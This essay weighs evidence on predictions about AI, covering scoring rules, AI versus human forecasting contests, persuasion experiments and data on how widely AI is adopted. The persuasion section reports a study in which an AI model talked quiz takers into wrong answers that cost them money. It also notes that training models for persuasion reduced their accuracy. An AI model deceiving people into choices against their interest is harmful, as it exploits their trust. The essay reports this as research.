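Fisher and Severini think more data alone would not settle the disagreement. They argue that the camps differ over which period of history to reason from and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and that scientific proof cannot resolve such questions. They may well be right about predictions for 2060, but the two sides can at least assign probabilities to the same events over the next five years.

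### Scoring probabilities

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would "play the system" by announcing whatever scored best instead of what they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a scoring rule under which forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. In its common modern form, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

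Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Announcing 70% brings a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 100% brings no penalty if it rains and a penalty of 1 if it stays dry, for an expected average of 0.30. Announcing 50% brings a penalty of 0.25 either way. No announcement has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and a score with this property is called *proper*.

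Brier's original version also adds the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten real forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The real forecasts had the lower, better score because they distinguished wet days from dry ones.

The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks first. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products that eventually break. One imaginary forecaster had the best information about each product and used it correctly. Another had the same information but predicted failures too early and too confidently. Two proper scores ranked the accurate forecaster first, but an improper score, which rewards the probability density placed on the actual outcome,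 ranked the overconfident one first. People who judge AI forecasters by who made the boldest correct prediction also risk rewarding overconfidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the world they describe a median outcome, and others in the debate give a median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Such forecasts are hard to score. Two people can both have a median of 2050 while one gives a 40% chance of upheaval by 2030 and the other gives 1%, a large difference that the shared median doesn't show. Both have in effect given a 50% chance of upheaval by 2050, so each gets a Brier score of 0.25 on that question whatever happens. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) adds that a single-number forecast can be judged only if the forecaster knew beforehand which scoring rule would apply, or which quantity to report, such as a mean or a median. A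 forecast of "2050" alone may be a median, a mean or a most likely year.

Taggart and colleagues show that a median forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can be scored before it does, at a fixed checking date, if the scorer treats all later dates as the same. If it has not arrived by the end of 2035, a median of 2030 counts as five years off, while medians of 2040 and 2100 receive no penalty. Averages can't be scored this way because they depend on how far past the checking date the later dates fall. Even with medians, ranking forecasters reliably requires many cases, and there will be only one arrival of transformative AI.

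Asking for probabilities at several dates is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an upheaval a 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, and another gives 10%, 25%, 40% and 55%. If nothing happens by the end of 2030, their squared errors add up to 0.01 and 0.54. If the upheaval comes in 2029, they add up to 1.73 and 0.64. The *continuous ranked probability score*, one of the proper scores in the simulation, does the same for every possible date instead of four. Four dates for one event are still only one case, so the result shows who did better this time but is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general.

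### Faults that spoil a test

Vague words are the biggest obstacle to testing a claim. Two sides can agree on a sentence that contains "meaningfully", "relatively few" or "drastic" and still disagree about what every result shows. Each of these words needs a margin or a count, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the person who used the word about borderline cases, such as whether a lead of two points would be meaningful, or a lead of five.

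Moving a threshold after the result can be honest, since people do discover that they measured the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues have a sensible rule for their own benchmark, which is that anyone who replaces the judge has to issue a new version and run everything again. For forecasts, this would mean that the old question resolves under its old wording and the improved question starts over with a new date. Failed predictions also have to stay on the public page, because publishing forty predictions and later mentioning only the nine that came true is another way of moving the threshold.

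Measures for which both sides predict similar results are harder to notice, because the results can be spectacular. Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents all allow that AI capabilities may keep rising quickly, so a new benchmark record usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same is true of corporate investment in AI and the number of people who have tried a chatbot. Before spending a year collecting such data, it is worth asking each camp how likely it thinks a given result is, and dropping the question if the answers are only a few percentage points apart, unless the rare result would be worth waiting for.

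## Can AI outdo trained people at forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor's two most concrete predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction applies particularly to teams of people with simple automated tools. Researchers have now run contests and experiments that bear on both predictions. Scott Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had thought about the forecasting prediction longer than any of their others and had found no decisive refutation.

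### The irreducible-error argument

Both predictions rest on the claim that trained people are already close to the irreducible error, the part that comes from chance. If so, a cleverer forecaster could barely improve on them.

The squared-error score for probability forecasts, Brier's, makes the argument precise. Let *p* be the probability of an event given everything that anyone could have found out beforehand, and let *f* be the probability that a forecaster announces. The forecaster's expected penalty is

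expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second comes from the forecaster's mistake. If *p* is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, which is the score of a perfect forecaster. Someone who announces 60% on every such question is off by ten percentage points and scores 0.22. If trained teams usually get within ten points of *p*, no AI can beat them by more than 0.01, however intelligent it is.

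The weak point is the phrase "everything that anyone could have found out". Suppose a candidate looks 70% likely to win on the polls, but turnout records from every district would move the estimate to 95% in half of such races and to 45% in the other half. A forecaster with the records has an expected penalty of about 0.15, well below the 0.21 that seemed irreducible to someone with only the polls. The argument therefore depends on whether good human teams already have nearly all the obtainable information that matters. A machine that can read every local newspaper in a country might have much more of it.

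The argument applies less well to persuasion, because a persuader tries to change the outcome, which a forecaster can't do. Chance limits how well anyone can predict a listener's reaction, but a limit on persuasion itself would have to come from people's resistance to being persuaded. That resistance may well be strong, since people are used to others trying to sell them things, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

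### Superforecasters who never saw the questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Half of the benchmark consists of "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half consists of "market questions", which come from prediction platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

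In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models that search for news, break each question into smaller ones and produce forecasts, which another model turns into a final figure. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

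The institute tested the assumption that each system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption holds, was 0.41 for Cassi. For the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. But a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, since a small or noisy comparison can produce a high p-value even when they differ.

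Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objected to how the institute compares them with AI. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming that none of those questions were put to newer models. The institute therefore has to estimate how much easier or harder the new questions are. Suppose superforecasters averaged a penalty of 0.08 in 2024 and an AI averages 0.08 in 2026. If the newer questions are easier by 0.02 and the estimate misses this, the AI only appears to have caught up. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

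Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds two complaints. The first is that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, even though the company regards teamwork as part of the method and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The second is that an AI can do well on market questions by copying the market's price. The institute had found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

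Good Judgment has a commercial interest in whether AI can beat trained forecasters, and it is building its own AI forecasting tools, but the objection about the questions is still correct. ForecastBench is decent evidence that AI has improved enormously, but much weaker evidence about whether AI or people are ahead by a point or two.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

People and AIs answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. In the spring Cup, people had come first and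 second and an AI third. According to Alexander, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the entries of four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

This is a poor test of the prediction, though. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and they competed individually. Besides politics, the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Each Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of human and bot entrants, so luck plays a large part in who comes first. One bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring and was fortieth partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition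 matches. Its author works with Preseen and had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs a series of contests, now called FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026), that comes much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor described. It sets a team of bots against a team of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In February, Metaculus projected that AI could pass these professionals by mid-2027.

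According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 season, all the bots first competed on 198 scored questions that the professionals never saw, and the ten best formed the bot team. The two teams then forecast the same 99 scored questions. Choosing the bot team on separate questions matters because picking the ten bots that scored best on the shared questions would partly have meant picking the luckiest. The ten professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots couldn't see those forecasts or discussions, but they answered in the last hour and a half, so they may occasionally have had slightly fresher news. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

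The score for a question that resolves "yes" is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals' probability. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals give 60% to an event that then happens, the bots score +5 for a forecast of 63% and −20 for a forecast of 49%. The table shows the average score for each season for which Metaculus reports this comparison.

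| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0, calculated below |

For four seasons the bots showed no clear improvement relative to people, but then most of the gap disappeared in less than a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figure, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. On a leaderboard of individuals, people held nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten bots, losing to the professionals by about 12 points a question.

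The professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, the margin was often larger. Under logarithmic scoring, a confident mistake lowers the score sharply, so large losses on a few questions can cancel out small wins on many others in the average.

### How large a lead could FutureEval detect?

The summer result is sometimes easy to misread as proof of a tie. What it can show depends on the *standard error*, which measures how far an average would typically stray from the true gap because of which questions happened to come up. For a normal distribution, a two-sided p-value of 0.935 means that the result lies only 0.082 standard errors from zero. The average was 0.26 points from zero, so

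standard error = 0.26 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 3.2 points

The published comparison between seasons provides a check. The spring interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, and combining that with 3.2 gives a standard error of 3.7 for the difference between the seasons. The difference was 0.99 points, which gives a p-value of 0.79, close to the 0.784 that Wilson reports.

The 95% interval for the summer gap extends about 6.3 points (1.96 standard errors) either side of the result. The summer result is therefore compatible with professionals leading by six points or with AI leading by almost as much. An AI lead of six points would be equivalent to forecasting about 64% instead of 60% on events that happen, a difference many people would call meaningful.

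More questions would narrow the interval, but slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number. If the summer season had about 100 shared questions, as the spring one did, the score on a single question varied with a standard deviation of about 3.2 × √100 = 32 points. In spring this spread was only about 18. To have an 80% chance of finding a real lead at the usual 5% level, a contest needs a lead of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 to clear it four times in five). The required number of questions is

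questions needed = (2.8 × spread ÷ true lead)²

| True lead, in points | Questions needed with the summer spread of 32 | With the spring spread of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 25 |
| 5 | 320 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 640 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.26 | 119,000 | 38,000 |

Confirming the professionals' summer lead would take 119,000 questions, which is impractical. The answer would also hardly be worth knowing, because the lead amounts to the difference between forecasting 60% and 59.8%. Confirming a lead of five points would be feasible, since it would take about three summers' worth of questions.

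Combining the two seasons of 2026 already gives a slightly more precise estimate. Their average, weighted by precision, is about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1, so an average AI lead of five points over the two seasons looks unlikely. The bots may have improved between the seasons, which makes the average weaker evidence about the bots of December.

### Will AI stop at the human level?

Alexander begins his case that AI won't level off with a trend line. He reports that the scores of language models without special preparation rise by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's forecasting scale, where he puts professionals at about 36. Developers can add a *scaffold*, a program that guides a model through research and calculation, which Metaculus had estimated was worth nine months of model progress. On that basis, he put the best systems at about 31 in July 2026, about six months from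 matching professionals. He expected to have a good idea within a year of whether AI would level off, and a decisive answer within two.

AI forecasting systems also seem likely to improve further, wherever the limit for forecasting as a whole may be. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The system can do research in half an hour that would take the paper's author a week, but it still can't open some web pages and sometimes makes elementary mistakes with probability. Developers can probably fix some of these faults.

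Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling, and Alexander describes and replies to his argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* In 2010, Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. If a crowd of people betting their own money can barely improve on a model that uses two or three facts, perhaps the remaining error is due to chance.

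Alexander answers that leagues design sport to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even. In the football data, adding information about each team's quality to the model helped only about twice as much as moving from the model to the market, so the market's gain was respectable by comparison. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage over the model stayed small in those games.

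Alexander also notes that the professionals beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13 on the squared-error score, while the sports markets beat one by 0.04. This shows, as he says, that politics is more predictable than football, but not that forecasters have much room left to improve. Always saying 50% gives a penalty of 0.25, so the professionals still have a penalty of about 0.12, and any share of that could be irreducible. Only a forecaster who scored better than the professionals would show that some of it can be removed.

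Alexander gives about 70% to the possibility that AI will go far beyond the best people. To estimate how far, he uses three analogies, on a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100:

- The advance from people to AI might match the advance from simple models to prediction markets, which would put the limit at about 56.
- It might match the lead that Samotsvety, an elite team of forecasters, claims over ordinary superforecasters. That gives 65.
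- It might match the gap between the best human chess and the best machine chess, which gives 85.

Alexander acknowledges that these are guesses. He estimated some of the reference points with rough arithmetic that relied partly on AI, and Samotsvety's published record is partly promotional. The chess analogy also assumes what is in dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting differs from chess. Even so, the estimates indicate how large the disagreement is. If a market of strong forecasters gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, Alexander estimates that the three hypothetical AIs would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

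Those figures correspond to leads of at most about 8, 11 and 22 points in FutureEval's scoring. By the calculation above, a contest with the same spread as the summer's would need roughly 140 questions to detect the smallest lead and fewer than 20 to detect the largest. If Alexander is right, ordinary tournaments should show that fairly soon.

### What lead would refute the prediction

*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, only "soon-to-be falsified" is defensible. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, so an AI that only matches them does not falsify the prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, Alexander says that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions, but the FutureEval results support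 only "equal".

Parity is also weak evidence for either view over the other. AI would produce scores like those of 2026 if its ability had a ceiling just above the human level, or if it were still improving and had only just reached that level. In the season before Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, the bots trailed by nearly 18 points, but the prediction no longer has that margin.

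A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. That difference may change how companies and governments make decisions even if AI never becomes any more accurate. The prediction was about accuracy, so AI matching human forecasters at a lower cost doesn't count against it.

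A test that could refute the prediction needs a narrower set of questions than current contests use. FutureEval's spring questions included some on Tesla's deliveries and US petrol prices. The bot team beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers, by about 3.5 points, but did worse on yes-or-no questions, by 2.5 points, and on multiple-choice questions, by 5. There were few questions of each type, and the differences may be luck. But elections and wars mostly produce yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a lead that came from forecasting commodity prices and delivery figures would not refute the prediction.

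Under one possible rule, a team of at least ten trained forecasters and a team of AI systems would answer the same 320 questions about elections, wars, treaties and sanctions at the same time. The people could use search engines and spreadsheets but no AI forecaster. The prediction would fail if the AI team led by an average of five points or more. If the spread is the same as in the summer, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. If the two teams were equally good, the AI would lead by five points through luck in fewer than one in 300 contests. If its true lead were eight points, it would lead by at least five about 95% of the time. The questions have to be reasonably independent, because twenty questions about one war may all depend on the same ceasefire.

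The five-point margin is a judgment call, and one chosen by Narayanan and Kapoor would be more convincing. The rule about tools may be hard to enforce because top forecasters already use AI for research. One forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that they treat the company's AI like another professional on the team.

The public contests now planned won't be large enough to settle whether AI forecasts better than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to compete with people throughout 2027, but on only about 35 questions. With a spread of 18 to 32 points per question, one side would have to lead by 6 to 11 points before anyone could rule out luck.

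As of December 2026 the forecasting prediction still holds, though it looks fairly likely to fail within the two years Alexander allowed. Its failure would still leave open how well AI makes conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Governments mostly need forecasts of this kind, and Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at them.

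### Persuasion: changing opinions and causing costly acts

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about political issues and rated how much they agreed with a statement. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

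Gains of that size count against the idea that persuasion has a low ceiling, because developers evidently had room to improve. But they don't show that the models became more persuasive than trained people. The participants also lost nothing by changing their answers. Someone can move ten points towards a policy on a hundred-point scale and never vote, donate or argue differently because of it.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) paired 900 people with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for short online debates. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in about 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Those debaters were ordinary participants, but *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human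 experts on polarized U.S. political issues* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against experts. GPT-4's written messages were about as persuasive as the experts', and more persuasive on some issues. This is roughly the parity that ForecastBench reports for forecasting, and a model from 2023 achieved it, although again only for opinions.

The study that comes closest to the prediction is *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025). People took an online quiz in which correct answers could earn them money, while a partner tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The partner was either another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the correct answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. When arguing for wrong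 answers, the AI succeeded about 46% of the time and the human persuaders about 35%. The people the AI misled scored lower and earned less.

Here an AI talked people into acts that cost them money, and did it clearly better than human persuaders who had money at stake. This counts against the prediction more directly than anything yet found in forecasting, especially because much more capable models have appeared since. But the human persuaders were recruited from the internet and had no particular training, and the sums were small. Quiz takers who don't know the answer to a trivia question also have little reason to resist a confident partner, whereas people know a good deal about their own savings or jobs.

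The prediction also depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. The quiz takers were pursuing their interest, but the AI had deceived them into believing that a wrong answer was right. Most successful frauds work the same way, so excluding such cases would leave the prediction with little practical importance. Persuading people to do something they know will hurt them is much harder, and the quiz provides no evidence about it.

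The prediction about persuasion is therefore weakened but not refuted. A better test would replace the recruits with professionals, such as experienced fundraisers or salespeople, and the quiz with a choice that people understand. Participants might receive $50 and then talk to someone who tries to get them to swap it for a plainly worse offer. The researchers would return the money afterwards. If professionals succeeded with 35% of people and an AI with 45%, about 370 participants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This experiment would be small for the field, and much quicker than a forecasting test that has to wait for the outcomes of several hundred elections and wars.

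## Is diffusion slow?

Forecasting contests measure AI's capabilities rather than its diffusion, which depends on how people use it. Researchers now have plenty of data on whether diffusion will take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but either side can easily find numbers to support its view. Figures published in 2026 for the share of organisations that use AI range from about 20% to 88%.

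Whether diffusion is slow depends on which quantity is measured. The number of people who have opened a chatbot, the hours of work done with AI and the number of diagnoses made by AI are growing at different rates.

### People who have tried AI

Among the measures of diffusion, individual use has grown fastest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* estimates that 62% of Americans used generative AI, at work or at home, in May 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly 90% of these users said they used it every week, but only about a quarter said they used it every day.

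Comparisons with older technologies are fair only if each is counted from a similar starting point. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) starts each count at the first mass-market product. Counted this way, generative AI has spread faster at work than the PC did, and its overall use has outpaced both the PC and the internet by a wider margin. The table adds longer histories from Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* and PYMNTS's *Study Finds Americans Make AI a Daily Habit at Record Speed*.

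| Technology in the United States | Counted from | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | First households | 70% of households | About 60 years |
| Electricity | First households | 70% of households | About 40 years |
| Internet | Opening to the public, mid-1990s | 90% of adults | About 25 years |
| Personal computer | First mass-market product | 20% of adults | 3 years |
| Smartphone | First iPhone, June 2007 | Just over half of adults | 5½ years |
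| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 62% of people surveyed | 3½ years |

Electricity had to be wired into each house and PCs were expensive, whereas most people could try a chatbot for free on a device they already owned. Epoch AI also finds that adoption times had been falling for most of the twentieth century, so AI's fast adoption partly continues an old trend. Smartphones also spread quickly, and few people would call them abnormal.

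*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticises a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Social networks start slowly because they are useless until a user's friends join, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue. The chart also stops early, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users.

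Both camps would have expected many people to try a free chatbot, so the 62% hardly favours either.

### Hours of use

Narayanan and Kapoor object to user counts mainly because they don't show how much each person uses AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They suggest that, measured by hours, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. The 2025 guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

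The share of work hours involving AI has grown since then. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the survey by Bick and colleagues, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week by the second quarter of 2026. It assisted 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in the survey's earlier rounds. The St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, estimates that Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using AI in early 2026. That is roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

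Those who think diffusion is fast reply that the average user is also using AI more. In the American survey, assisted hours grew by about 54% while weekly users grew by 39%. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found the same pattern for ChatGPT, where messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that the leading AI companies reached meaningful revenue unusually soon, and estimates that American consumers were getting $172 billion of value a year from generative AI by early 2026, 54% more than a year before.

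The reply is right about the direction, but revenue is a poor guide to how widely AI is used, because AI companies can evidently grow very fast while most of their customers barely use the product. Inc. Russia reports October 2026 figures from Ramp, which processes payments for more than 85,000 American firms. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI that month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group.

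It is still unclear whether AI takes up a larger share of working time than the PC did at the same stage. The comparisons published so far count users. Answering the question would require data on the share of working time that people spent using PCs three or four years after the PC's launch.

### Firms

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied.

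Other estimates are much higher. Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that 45% of workers use generative AI for their jobs. Ramp finds that 57% of its customers pay for AI. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% adoption in a Goldman Sachs survey of firms whose owners had been through the bank's training programme. The AI Index reports 88% adoption among the organisations in its survey.

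| What was counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 | 45% |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | October 2026 | 57% |
| US labour force at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Alumni of Goldman Sachs' small-business programme | August 2026 | 86% |
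| Organisations in the AI Index survey | 2025 | 88% |

Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the Census data, finds that it rises from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. The rest has to come from who was asked and how. Allen mentions that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms answering the Census may count only substantial use.

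The wording of the survey question matters at least as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI use "in producing goods or services", and by Allen's figures the share using it was then a little under 10%. The new question covers "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows the same break for firms with at least 250 employees, from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Those firms' further rise to 40% by October is real growth, since the wording had not changed in between. Later that month, after an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again, and it now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI".

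Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* is a reason to be careful when quoting these numbers. Using the old question, it reported that employment-weighted use had slipped to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Within a year, use at large firms was well above its earlier level, at least as measured by the new question.

Use inside firms is still narrow. In the Census study, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions the bureau listed. Of the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, 18% said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds a similar pattern among workers. At least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half do so on fewer than 3%.

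This roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, in which businesses decide to use AI well before they reorganise around it. The superintelligence view makes no firm prediction about ordinary businesses in 2026, so this evidence counts little against it.

### Medicine and law

Narayanan and Kapoor support their forecast of slow diffusion in high-consequence work by citing about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most still run on regression models that are decades old. They also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

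By the Census count, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the 24.6% of all firms. But a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often for things like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That figure comes closest to measuring what was forecast, but it is two years old and may be out of date.

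Radiology has a longer record. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because of any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Radiology is therefore a good case for his view, since something other than AI's capability was apparently the obstacle.

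Public data on AI use in law are poor. About a third of firms in "professional, scientific and technical services" used AI at the end of 2025, but that category includes advertising agencies and engineers as well as lawyers. Narayanan distinguishes legal uses that process information, such as search and translation, from those that need judgement, such as building an argument. A survey would have to make the same distinction to test the forecast.

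So the forecast is holding up, but the evidence is limited because none of these surveys measures the share of important decisions that AI makes without a professional checking them.

### From 10% to 90%

On a logistic curve, the S-shape that adoption often follows, the odds of adoption, meaning the share of users divided by the share of non-users, grow by the same factor every year. If that factor is *g*,

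years from 10% to 90% = ln 81 ÷ ln *g*

The 81 is the factor by which the odds of adoption grow, from 1/9 at 10% adoption to 9 at 90%. Suppose adoption rises from 10% to 20% in two years. The odds then rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, or 1.5 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes ln 81 ÷ ln 1.5 = 10.8 years, even though the initial doubling looks explosive.

The same sum works for the real figures.

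| Quantity | Change | Growth in odds per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 66% | 9 |
| US workers using generative AI for their job | 33.3% to 45.2%, Q3 2024 to Q2 2026 | 33% | 15 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% to 6.3%, over 1¼ to 1¾ years | 30–44% | 12–17 |
| Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion | 11% to 12%, 2023 to 2024 | 10% | 45 |

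These estimates are rough. The firms' pace picked up during the year, so the first half alone would give 11 years and the second half 7. The workers' figure dipped in late 2024, and starting from the dip gives 11 years instead of 15. The doctors' 45 years is based on a change of one percentage point, and rounding alone could make it 22 years or several hundred. All four estimates also depend on the assumption that everyone eventually adopts, which early data can't confirm.

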